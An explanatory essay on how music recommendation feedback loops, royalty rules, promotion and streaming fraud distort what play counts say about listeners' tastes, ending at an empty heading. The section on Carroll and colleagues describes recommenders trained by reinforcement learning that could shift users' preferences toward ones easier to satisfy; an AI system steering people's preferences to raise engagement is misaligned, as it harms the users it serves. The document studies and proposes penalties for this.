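A streaming service uses past plays to decide what to recommend next, so a song's exposure changes over time. Those recommendations then influence what people play, creating a feedback loop. The loop can distort the record of what people like, and it may also change what they like. If a recommender helped form a listener's taste, it is unclear whether that taste is evidence that the recommender chose well.

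### How the loop works

The cycle has four steps:

1. The service logs what people play, skip and save.
2. Engineers train a recommender on the log.
3. The recommender scores the songs, and the service offers each listener the ones with the highest scores.
4. The service logs how people respond to those songs, and the next round of training uses the longer log.

Suppose listeners like two songs equally, but by chance song A has six plays and song B has five. The service always offers whichever song has more plays, and listeners accept half of its offers. After 100 offers, A has gained 50 plays on average, for a total of 56, while B still has five. A's share of the plays has risen from 55% to 92%, although listeners like both songs equally.

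The outcome depends on how the service uses the counts:

| Rule for choosing which song to offer | Expected plays of A | Expected plays of B |
|---|---|---|
| Always the song with more plays | 56 | 5 |
| At random, in proportion to past plays | About 33 | About 28 |
| Each song equally often | 31 | 30 |

Under the proportional rule, A's share stays at 55% on average, but it can rise or fall in a single run. If the process continued indefinitely, the share would settle at a level that depends mostly on luck in the early rounds, with a 95% chance of lying between 26% and 81%. The songs' popularity diverged across MusicLab's separate worlds for a similar reason.

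The feedback loop between recommendations and listening data corrects overestimates of a song's appeal more readily than underestimates. If a service ranks songs by the share of offers that listeners accept, it will soon stop offering a song they begin to reject. But if it never offers a song, it gets no evidence about whether listeners would accept that song.

Companies' routine tests reveal little about these long-run effects. In May 2026 NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming service, tested an additional source of recommendations for two weeks. Listening time per session rose by 1.0% for songs and 1.6% for podcasts, and users favourited 3.0% more of the playlists they were shown, according to *Multi-Modal Causal Disentanglement for Multi-Domain Sequential Audio Recommendation* (2026). These measures can't show whether people's listening became more or less varied, or whether their tastes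 changed.

### Two simulations

Nobody can rerun a streaming service's history without its recommender, so researchers often simulate the feedback loop between recommendations and users' choices. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that recommendations make each person's choices more diverse but reduce collective diversity, the variety across all users. Four months later, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* that individual diversity falls over time.

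The two simulations work in nearly the same way. Each simulated person makes as many choices a day as a real person in the data did. The adoption rate is the probability that she picks from a list of 20 recommended items. Otherwise she picks from a set in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are her own past favourites and 20% are new to her. The recommender retrains every month on the choices so far, and the simulation runs for two years.

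Both papers measure diversity with the Gini coefficient. They calculate each person's coefficient from the items that person has chosen, so a lower value means more diverse choices. The 2025 data cover purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers in 1,561 product categories and contain no music. After two years, individual Gini coefficients were 11% to 35% lower when people always followed recommendations than when they never did, depending on the algorithm. Collective diversity fell with most of the algorithms, by up to 28%.

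The 2026 paper also uses Amazon purchases, from 1,021 customers, but adds the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users, covering 9,254 artists. When it compares adoption rates after two years, it finds again that people who follow recommendations more often spread their choices more evenly. This difference was larger for music than for shopping. The fall in individual diversity appears only when the researchers keep the adoption rate fixed and follow the same simulated people from month to month. Invented numbers show how both results can hold at once:

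| Adoption rate | Individual Gini after one month | Individual Gini after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In either month, people who follow recommendations more often make more diverse choices. But over the two years, people's choices become less diverse at either adoption rate. The papers reach different conclusions mainly because they compare different things, and less because of the added music data.

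The fall over time is weak evidence that recommendations narrow people's listening. The simulation produced it at every adoption rate, including zero, so listening narrowed even when simulated listeners ignored the recommender. The model probably causes part of the fall by making them return to past favourites.

The Gini coefficient is also an odd measure of how diverse one person's listening is, because it ignores everything she hasn't played. Someone who plays a single song 20 times scores 0, which counts as perfectly diverse, while someone who plays one song ten times and ten other songs once each gets a less diverse score of 0.41. The 2026 paper acknowledges that, with one algorithm, the apparent gain in diversity on Last.fm came from people spreading their plays more evenly over music they already knew, not from exploring.

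In simulations, recommendations had mild effects on collective music listening. Full adoption of some algorithms more than doubled the overlap between Amazon customers' purchases, but none raised the overlap between Last.fm users' listening by more than 15%. The most popular music gained plays mainly from people who already listened to it.

### Diversity on Spotify

For their 2020 study, Anderson and colleagues examined about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million Spotify subscribers in July 2019. Their measure of consumption diversity, the generalist-specialist score, takes account of how similar songs are. It uses Spotify's playlist-trained embeddings and averages the similarity between each song a listener played and the centre of her listening:

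*GS = Σ w cos(s, μ) / Σ w*

Here s is a song's embedding, w is the number of times the listener played the song, and μ is her play-weighted average embedding. The score is high for a specialist, whose songs are close together, and low for a generalist. If she plays only one song, her score is 1. If she plays two songs equally often, and their embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, her score is about 0.71. With four such songs it is 0.5, and active users' scores also centre roughly there. Unlike a Gini coefficient, the score distinguishes someone who plays two Beatles songs from someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

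The researchers scored the diversity of each person's organic and programmed listening separately. For the vast majority of users, organic listening was more diverse. The researchers expected some difference, since Spotify recommends songs similar to those people already play, but they called its size striking. Because programmed listening includes editors' playlists, the difference doesn't measure the effect of algorithms alone.

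People's scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between July 2018 and July 2019. Those whose listening became more diverse over the year shifted towards their own playlists and away from radio, charts and other programmed listening.

Diversity was also associated with staying on Spotify and paying for it. The researchers compared people who were about equally active in July 2018 and checked what had happened a year later:

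| Group in July 2018 | Outcome a year later | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active subscribers | Had left | 30 points above average | 5 points above average |
| Highly active subscribers | Had left | 3 points above average | 7 points below average |
| Most active free users | Had subscribed | 3 points above average | 38 points above average |

The differences are in percentage points from the average for all subscribers or all free users. Anderson and colleagues stress that they can't tell whether diverse listening causes people to stay, since people who love music may both explore widely and keep their subscriptions. The study also doesn't establish that recommendations make listening narrower, because people may use them when they want more of the same and search on their own when they want something different.

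The same paper includes a randomised experiment on 540,000 users of the free service. For a week, Spotify varied how it chose songs for playlists for particular decades. Choosing songs close to each listener's taste instead of the most popular ones increased streams by 25.66% for specialists and 10.03% for generalists. Skips also rose, but by less. The results suggest that specialists are easier to serve, which could give a company a reason to prefer them, but the experiment didn't test whether these recommendations narrowed anyone's taste.

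### Experiments on recommendations

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues tested the effect of personalisation directly, though on podcasts rather than music. In April and May 2019, they showed a shelf of ten podcasts to 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For about half of them, chosen at random, a neural network selected the podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

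Personalisation increased podcast streams per user by 28.90%. To measure individual diversity, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

*H = −Σ s ln(s)*

Here s is the share of a person's podcast streams in each category, such as comedy or news. H is 0 if all the streams are in one category and about 0.69 if they are divided equally between two. Among people who streamed any podcasts, average entropy (H) was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. Personalisation also changed who streamed podcasts, which could bias this comparison, so the researchers estimated the effect on people who would have streamed one in either group. They found a similar fall of 11.29%. People's mixes of categories also became more different from one another, by 5.96% on the study's measure.

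The 2025 simulation found the opposite pattern, with individual diversity rising and collective diversity falling. But the two studies made different comparisons. Everyone in the podcast experiment received recommendations, and the control group was shown popular podcasts, which were bound to make people within each demographic group more alike. The researchers cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations had a neutral to positive effect on individual diversity and reduced collective diversity. They suggest that differences in the algorithm, the setting and the measure could all explain the disagreement.

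The experiment also increased podcast streams from outside the Home page, such as from search or the user's library, by 10.47%. Some people may have followed a recommended show and later returned to it through their library. Organic listening can therefore reflect earlier recommendations, which weakens the case for treating it as a clean record of what people want.

Most of these effects shrank quickly or disappeared after Holtz and colleagues' experiment ended. But the experiment could not show what years of recommendations do. The recommendations were not updated during the two weeks, so changes in listeners' behaviour could not affect them, and the shelf disappeared as soon as someone streamed or followed any podcast.

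A more recent field experiment, though not about music, provides evidence about the other half of the loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines how a campaign affected the amount of celebrity content in people's recommendations. The relative increase was largest, at 1.71%, for a group that had previously been shown a moderate amount of this content, and close to zero for the group that had been shown the most. The paper concludes that the recommender appears to have learned from people's responses to the campaign and adjusted what it showed them afterwards. Together, the two experiments support both links in the loop, but neither measures what happens to musical taste after many rounds.

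### Different kinds of listener

Average effects can hide differences between people who use a service in different ways. Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the guides*, followed 8,639 Deezer subscribers in France through 2019. They separated listening that began with an algorithm from listening that began with an editor's playlist, and sorted people into four groups by how they reached their music:

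| Type of user | Share of users | Typical mix: organic, algorithmic, editorial | Different songs as a share of plays | Plays of the 73 most popular artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very organic | 62% | 94%, 2%, 4% | 28% | 29% |
| Organic | 19% | 70%, 23%, 7% | 38% | 22% |
| Algorithmic | 11% | 36%, 58%, 6% | 39% | 17% |
| Editorial | 8% | 55%, 7%, 38% | 41% | 29% |

The division into groups is only for convenience, because the data contain no clear boundaries between them. The researchers calculated the share of different songs for each hour of the day and averaged the results.

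People who relied almost entirely on their own choices repeated songs the most. This does not necessarily contradict the Spotify result, because repetition and diversity are different measures. Someone who replays ten songs from ten genres is repetitive but has diverse taste by Spotify's measure, while someone who hears 500 different trance tracks is not repetitive but has narrow taste. The Spotify study also compared each person's organic and programmed listening, whereas this part of the Deezer study compares different people. When Villermet and colleagues compared the same people's listening across routes, they found that each group repeated songs most on the route it used most.

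In all four groups, algorithmic listening also leaned towards less popular artists and editorial listening towards more popular ones. So Deezer's algorithm in 2019 was not simply sending everyone to whatever was already most popular, unlike in the example with songs A and B. But the study is observational, so it doesn't show what these people would have played without recommendations.

Streaming services may also broaden people's listening by giving them a large catalogue. Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg followed a panel of listeners over time for *Changing Their Tune* (2017). According to Anderson and colleagues' summary, people who adopted streaming listened to more music and a greater variety of it. Recommendations could still narrow some of that listening, because adopting a streaming service changes far more than how songs are chosen.

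### When playing changes but liking doesn't

People can change what they play without changing what they like. If a service replaces the jazz on a listener's home page with trance, she will probably play more trance just because it is there. Her taste has changed only if she would now respond differently to the same selection of songs. One sign of this would be that her new behaviour lasts after the recommendations stop. In the podcast experiment, the new behaviour mostly didn't last.

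Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, studied attitudes to electronic music over 12 weeks. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't often listen to it, and randomly divided them into two groups balanced by initial attitudes. During the middle four weeks, participants heard a three-minute mix of electronic music every weekday. One group heard a different genre each day, and the other always heard trance. Participants received no recommendations during the first and last four weeks.

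To measure openness, the researchers asked whether participants would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day. Each "yes" scored one point. Among the 94 people in the analysis, openness was significantly higher just after the four weeks of listening than at the start. A month later, it was no longer significantly different from the starting level. The median score was already four out of five at the start, so many participants had little room to score higher. The two groups did not differ significantly.

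The result suggests that a month of recommendations can make people more receptive to unfamiliar music, at least for a while. But the study had no comparison group that heard no electronic music, so it can't separate the effect of listening from the effect of answering the same questions repeatedly or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. In the final survey, participants rated their earlier openness at 2.94 out of 5 on average and their current openness at 3.48. This increase is clearer than the one in the repeated measurements, but it relies on people's memory of their earlier attitudes.

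The study also found a difference between curiosity and liking. After each session, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group did so, compared with nine in the trance group. But the varied group tended to like the music less, although the evidence for this was weak. A service that logged only playlist visits might have concluded that the varied group enjoyed the music more.

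### Estimating shifts in preference

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to predict, before a company deploys a recommender, how it would change people's preferences. They argue that ordinary engagement measures ignore such changes. A system that completely replaced someone's preferences but kept her engaged would appear to be working well.

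They are especially concerned about reinforcement learning, which can train a recommender to maximise engagement over a long period. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content is available for them. A system trained this way can therefore score better by moving people towards the preferences that are easier to satisfy, even if nobody designed it to do so. Training a system only on the next choice doesn't reward these shifts, but the system can still change preferences as a side effect.

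As in matrix factorisation, their model gives each person an embedding, u, and each item another, x, and the value of the item to her is u·x. The difference is that u can change after each set of recommendations. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers collect records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what they chose.
2. They assume a rule that connects preferences to choices, so that people are more likely to choose items they value more.
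3. They train a neural network to estimate each person's next preferences from her history. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, they judge the estimates by whether, combined with the rule, they predict her next choice.
4. They simulate the new recommender. It offers some items, the network estimates the person's preferences, and the rule generates a choice. They add this choice to her history and repeat the process.

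To judge the predicted changes, the researchers list some "safe shifts", which are changes they consider unlikely to be harmful, and measure how far the recommender departs from them. They don't try to define good preferences. The simplest benchmark is no change. But people's tastes change for many reasons, so the researchers also propose "natural" shifts, the changes that would happen if the person received random recommendations.

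The distance from the benchmark is

*D = Σ E[x·u(recommender) − x·u(safe)]*

The sum runs over time, x is the item the person chooses under the recommender, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Suppose the first number in each embedding stands for calm music and the second for energetic music. With random recommendations, a listener's preferences would be (0.5, 0.5). A recommender that mostly plays energetic songs changes them to (0.2, 0.9). If she then chooses a purely energetic song, (0, 1), its value to her is 0.9 instead of the 0.5 it would have been under her natural preferences, so the choice adds 0.4 to D. If she would have valued the song just as much without the recommender's influence, the choice would add nothing.

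In simulations, the method predicted changes in preferences almost as well as a method given an exact model of the simulated users. On the researchers' measure of unwanted shifts, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning scored 35% worse than one that optimized only for the next choice. The next-choice recommender scored 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for unwanted shifts, which still produced engagement.

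These results show that the method can work when people behave as the simulation assumes. They aren't evidence that any music service has changed its users' preferences this much. The method also depends on a rule for inferring preferences from choices, so it has the problems of revealed preference and could count a change in someone's routine as a change in her taste.

The benchmark is also open to question. Random recommendations only approximate having no recommender, since a listener without one would still hear music from friends, films and the radio. A natural change in taste is also not necessarily better. A listener might discover a kind of music through recommendations and love it for the rest of her life, and the method could flag this as a departure from her natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will sometimes penalise harmless systems, and they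 intend a large distance to prompt further investigation, not to prove that a change is bad.

### Whether an acquired taste is evidence

Suppose a streaming service plays a listener a lot of trance and she comes to love it. The company could cite her enthusiasm as proof that its recommendations suit her. A critic could answer that the company is using a taste it created as evidence.

The philosopher Jon Elster examines a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive because they adjust to the available options without the person intending it. He uses them to criticise the utilitarian view that a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants. If the fox doesn't want the grapes only because it can't have them, its contentment doesn't show that going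 without them is good for it.

Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from those formed by learning. Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the country has a preference based on experience, which should survive a return to the city. An adaptive preference is more likely to reverse when the options change. This suggests testing a trance fan's preference by letting her hear plenty of other music and seeing whether she still returns to trance.

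Unlike the fox, she can reach the alternatives, because she can search the whole catalogue, although she can't search for a song she doesn't know exists. She has also come to enjoy something new, which people usually count as a gain, whereas the fox talked himself out of wanting the grapes. Elster's argument applies most clearly to a listener who says she doesn't care for jazz when she has hardly heard any.

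Defenders of recommendation can reply that people acquire all their musical tastes through exposure. People learn to enjoy the music that their parents, friends and local radio stations play, and they often like it more after hearing it repeatedly. If a taste didn't count as evidence of what listeners value because someone else had selected the music, no musical taste would count.

A comparison with radio, which shaped taste long before streaming did, makes this reply more persuasive. Villermet and colleagues compared their Deezer users with French radio stations and found that most stations repeated songs more than any of the four groups of users did. Two eclectic public stations, FIP and France Musique, repeated them less. The popularity of the artists that users played was close to the middle of the range for the stations. A critic who thinks algorithms are unique in narrowing taste would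 have to explain why a pop station that plays a short list of hits all day does not narrow it too.

The reply shows that the listener's enjoyment is genuine, whatever its origin. But the company also claims that it chose well among the songs it could have played. Her enjoyment supports this claim only if she would have been less likely to come to enjoy a song that suited her less. Radio stations have the same problem. A recommender adds to it by adjusting to each person's responses and counting them as confirmation, particularly if the company has trained it to favour tastes that are easy to satisfy.

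Bayes' theorem shows how repetition can weaken the evidence. Say that a song suits a listener if she would choose it over most others after hearing them all equally often, and suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a particular song does. With invented numbers, she likes 60% of the songs that suit her at first hearing and 20% of those that don't. If she likes this song at first hearing, the chance that it suits her rises to

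*0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75*

After 20 plays, familiarity has made most songs more enjoyable, and she likes 80% of the songs that suit her and 70% of those that don't. If the service asks only then whether she likes the song, a "yes" raises the chance to just

*0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.53*

A listener who enjoys a song after a streaming service has played it to her 20 times would probably have come to enjoy another song if the service had played that one 20 times instead. To find out which suits her better, the service would have to play her both songs equally often and then let her choose.

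## How royalties, promotion and fraud distort the signal

Streaming services pay by the play, so artists, record labels and fraudsters have a financial reason to raise play counts. Some artists accept lower royalties in return for more recommendations. Fraudsters use software to play songs when no one is listening.

### Payment after 30 seconds

In the usual arrangement, a service puts part of its revenue into a pool and divides it in proportion to streams:

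*payment for a song = royalty pool × streams of the song / all streams*

If a $1 million royalty pool covers 250 million streams, a song with 250,000 streams earns $1,000. MusicRadar's *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform* reports that a play on Spotify earns a royalty after 30 seconds. Listening to the rest of the song adds nothing to the royalty, so an hour of four-minute songs produces 15 paid plays, while an hour of 31-second tracks produces 116.

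Some uploaders clearly respond to this rule. In 2014 the American band Vulfpeck released *Sleepify*, an album of ten silent tracks, each just over 30 seconds long, and asked fans to play it on repeat while they slept. It earned about $20,000 before Spotify took it down. Spammers also upload tracks just over 30 seconds long, and Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* lists these among the targets of a filter Spotify announced in 2025.

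In 2023 Spotify decided to cut royalties for rain sounds and white noise, as Taylor (2023) reported in Fortune. A noise track now had to last at least two minutes to earn anything. Someone who plays noise through eight hours of sleep can generate 929 plays of a 31-second track but only 240 of a two-minute one. Spotify also stopped paying for tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. That makes it less profitable to upload thousands of tracks with a few plays each, but it also gives an artist whose song has 990 streams a strong reason to get ten more.

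### Whether songs have changed

Musicians and journalists often say that the 30-second rule has changed songwriting. Listeners leave about a third of songs within 30 seconds, so a slow introduction could cost an artist money. Hit songs have changed in the expected direction. Hubert Léveillé Gauvin (2018), in *Drawing listener attention in popular music*, analysed 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015 and found that the average wait before the singing starts fell from about 23 seconds to about five. Dan Kopf calculated for Quartz in 2019 that the average song on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, also shortened from 3 minutes 50 seconds in 2013 to about 3 minutes 30 seconds in 2018.

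These measurements don't show that royalties caused the change. Most of the period in which introductions shrank came before Spotify opened in the United States in 2011. Radio stations also wanted songs that caught attention quickly, and a streaming listener can skip a dull opening whether or not anyone gets paid at 30 seconds. Both analyses cover only hits, so writers may not have changed much, and audiences may have begun to favour songs with quick openings. The evidence that the threshold has affected ordinary songwriting is much weaker than the evidence that it produced 31-second tracks.

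### Discovery Mode

Artists can also get more plays by giving up part of their royalties. In Discovery Mode, which Spotify introduced in 2020, an artist or label selects songs to prioritise, and Spotify makes them more likely to come up in some programmed listening, mainly radio and autoplay. The artist pays nothing in advance, but Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from the songs' plays in those settings. Plays from elsewhere, such as searches, earn the full rate.

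Spotify doesn't publish the size of the Discovery Mode boost, but suppose it is 20%. If a recommender gives song A a score of 0.55 and song B a score of 0.50, and B's label has joined Discovery Mode, B's score rises to 0.60 and the service plays it first.

An artist who joins needs about 43% more plays in those places to break even, since 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. The plays have to come from somewhere, however. In 2021 two members of the US House of Representatives, Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson, wrote to Spotify asking whether the programme would start a "race to the bottom". Their worry can be put in numbers. Imagine two artists who share 2,000 radio plays, where an artist who joins alone gets 1,500 of them. The table gives each artist's royalties, measured in plays at the full rate:

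| | Artist 2 stays out | Artist 2 joins |
|---|---|---|
| Artist 1 stays out | 1,000 each | Artist 1: 500; artist 2: 1,050 |
| Artist 1 joins | Artist 1: 1,050; artist 2: 500 | 700 each |

Each artist earns more by joining, whatever the other does, but if both join they each earn 30% less than if neither had. The example assumes the programme doesn't increase total listening. If it helped people find music they would otherwise have missed, artists as a group could gain.

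Other critics compare Discovery Mode to payola, the practice of secretly paying radio stations to play records. Spotify tells users in general terms that commercial considerations may influence recommendations, but it doesn't label individual songs. Spotify says in its defence that Discovery Mode lets artists without a marketing budget reach new listeners, and that the boost guarantees nothing because the system will recommend a song less if listeners respond badly.

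Plays of a promoted song are some evidence of taste, because the people who hear it are real and can skip it. But promotion raises the song's exposure for reasons unrelated to taste, so its play count overstates its appeal. Promotion can inflate saves in the same way. In 2023 Spotify reported that songs in Discovery Mode, its promotion programme, gained an average of 50% more saves and 44% more playlist additions in their first month. Those gains could come entirely from more people hearing the songs.

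### Plays without listeners

Artificial streaming produces plays that don't come from anyone's wish to hear the music. It usually involves automated accounts, or bots, though fraudsters also take over real users' accounts or pay people to play songs. Some want royalties, and others want to make a song look popular. Spotify's total music payouts grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, and the company says in *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION* that "big payouts entice bad actors".

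Fake plays take money from other musicians because the pool is fixed. If a fraudster adds 2.5 million plays to the 250 million in the earlier example, he collects about $9,900, and the song that earned $1,000 now earns $990, a loss few musicians would notice.

Nobody knows exactly how common streaming fraud is, because successful fraud looks like ordinary listening. The Centre national de la musique, a French public body, reported in 2023 that at least 1% to 3% of streams in France in 2021 were fake. That estimate relied on what the services had detected.

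Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time to play AI-generated songs and collected more than $8 million in royalties, according to *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026). He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had sought close to four years. Smith must also return the $8 million.

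Such fraud is hard to spot partly because the plays can be spread over many songs. In one month of 2023, the bots produced 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Divided among 10,000 accounts, that is about 270 plays a day each, far more than most people manage. But Smith had hundreds of thousands of songs. If the plays were divided evenly among 200,000 of them, each song would get only about 400 in a month, which would not look unusual. A service that checked only for songs with sudden surges would probably miss the fraud.

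In March 2018, a distributor, one of the companies that deliver musicians' recordings to streaming services, flagged Smith's streams as abuse. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) reports that he called a later warning "absolutely wrong and crazy" and kept collecting royalties for years.

The prosecution was about money, but fake plays can also distort recommendations. If many bots play both an obscure song and a current hit, collaborative filtering will count them as listeners who like both and may recommend the obscure song to the hit's real fans. Real people may then play it, much as false popularity led to some real popularity in the later MusicLab experiment.

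### AI-generated tracks

Smith needed an enormous number of songs, which generative AI now makes cheap to produce. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives Deezer's figures. In October 2026 the company was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and they made up more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI tracks have 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, real listening to AI music is about 0.3% of all streams. This is a rough estimate, since 85% is the top of Deezer's range and the two figures may cover different periods.

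Still, many listeners probably have AI music in their playlists without realising it. In a survey by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's internal data show that 57% of people do (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). If both figures described the same people, at least 31% would be mistaken. The survey covered users of many services, so the real share may be different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that such mistakes are common.

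In an earlier Deezer survey of 9,000 people, 97% failed a blind test with two AI-generated songs and one human one. With only three songs in the test, the ones chosen may have been unusually deceptive. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of participants passed.

Adding an AI song to a playlist is still decent evidence that the listener likes how it sounds, but weaker evidence that she values it, because she may care who made it. In the 2025 survey, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. Deezer plans to let its users exclude it from search results before the end of 2026. If listeners know which of the songs they have played were AI-generated, their use of that setting will be better evidence of whether they want AI music than their earlier plays are.

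### Spotify's excluded tracks

On 20 October 2026, Spotify announced that it had excluded more than 50 million tracks from its recommendations that year as spam or "slop" (low-quality content produced in bulk, often with AI). Listeners may still find these tracks on the service, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026). Separately, Spotify says it has deleted more than 75 million tracks for serious or repeated violations of its rules. It gave no period for that total and had announced the same number in September 2025, so the two announcements may count some of the same tracks.

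Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) quotes a statement that "no single signal catches slop or spam on its own". Spotify combines listeners' engagement and feedback with upload patterns, information about the track and the results of several AI detectors. It revised the system over six months after studying tracks that people ignored, rejected or skipped. On its website, Spotify promises only to "strive" to keep such content out of recommendations.

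The policy still allows AI music. Houghton (2026) reports in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* that Spotify pays royalties on genuine plays of AI tracks, whereas its competitor Tidal pays nothing for fully AI-generated ones. Spotify also labels profiles that present an AI-generated artist as "AI Personas". It generally leaves these artists out of recommendations, though their followers may still hear them there.

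### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this idea, now called Goodhart's law, its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law applies if people gain by raising a measure and can do so without increasing what it is supposed to measure.

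Bot plays are an almost perfect example of distortion, because they raise the count when nobody hears the music. Silent tracks and 31-second spam are also examples, because their makers designed them to meet the definition of a paid play. Shortening a song's introduction only to get people past 30 seconds is a mild example. But many listeners may prefer songs that start quickly, in which case the extra plays reflect real liking.

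Discovery Mode is a less clear case. It inflates total plays, but the share of listeners who stay with a song when the service offers it remains informative. The law doesn't apply to AI music that people choose to replay, unless someone has manipulated the count. It also doesn't apply to a song that autoplays in an empty room, because nobody is trying to raise the count.

Spammers can adapt to filters. If Spotify uses skips to identify slop, a spammer has a reason to program bots that don't skip. Spotify expects to keep updating its system as tactics change.

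### What filtering can restore

A good fraud filter can make a service's total play count much more accurate but still leave the counts for some songs badly wrong. Suppose a service has a million plays, 3% of them fake, and its filter removes 90% of the fake plays and 1% of the real ones. About 963,000 plays remain, of which 3,000, or 0.3%, are fake. But if a song had 50 real plays and 1,000 fake ones, about 100 fake plays would remain, making up two-thirds of its count.

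The filter's mistakes also fall unevenly, because a fan who plays one song hundreds of times, or someone who loops a quiet album all night, can look like a bot. Removing their plays would erase some of the most devoted listening. Deezer says it filters out 99.9% of AI-made music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). Even at that rate, about 90 of the 90,000 AI-made tracks that arrive each day would get through, and a company can't easily count the ones it has failed to recognise.

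A spam filter that relied heavily on skips could bury unfamiliar styles of music, because people may skip them for the same reasons they skip slop. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that Deezer has also announced it will delete some tracks that nobody has played for several months. Many of those are probably worthless, but a song can go unplayed because the service never offered it to anyone.

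Deleting fake plays doesn't recover the real plays they displaced. If fraud pushed a song into people's recommendations for a year, they spent part of that year hearing it instead of something else, and later recommenders may have been trained on their responses. A fraud filter also can't correct for the boost that Spotify's Discovery Mode gives songs, because the resulting plays come from real people. Spotify could correct for the boost with inverse propensity weighting, but outside researchers don't know how large it was.

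## What can be inferred about value from engagement

Even if a service removed every fake play and corrected perfectly for exposure, it would still have to decide what the remaining plays mean, because people sometimes do things they wish they hadn't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach, but a host who goes by the number of chips eaten will refill it either way.

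### A listener with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this example into a mathematical model of a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and encounters a series of items, such as posts, videos or songs. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model uses four numbers:

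- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- **W** is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- **p** is the chance that impulse carries her on to the next item.

While she is interested, she plays at least one item, at least two with probability q, at least three with probability q², and so on. The expected number is therefore

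*1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)*

Each of these items gives her a net gain of v − W. Once her interest runs out, she leaves as soon as an item fails to appeal to her impulsive self. She plays at least one extra item with probability p and at least two with probability p², so the expected number of extra items is p/(1 − p). These are worth nothing to her, and each still costs her W. Adding the two parts of the session gives

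*expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The service introduces autoplay and keeps making it harder to resist, which raises p:

| Chance that impulse carries on (p) | Expected length in items | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

When p is above 5/6, the user's reflective self expects opening the app to leave her worse off, so she stops using it. As p rises, the company sees sessions get steadily longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value of p that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

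Sessions can also grow longer because the listener is getting more value from them. Better songs might hold her interest for longer, raising q to about 0.93 while p stays at 0. Her sessions would again grow from 10 to 14 items, but her utility would be 7 instead of 1. An A/B test that measured only session length would show the same result for both changes.

Appealing to impulse isn't always harmful either, because a song with an irresistible hook may also be a better song. Suppose the average value of an item rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Utility then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to zero by a p of about 0.9, when the average session is almost 19 items long. A company that maximised session length would help its users at first and harm them later, and it could not tell from its engagement data when the change came.

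### Whether music fits the model

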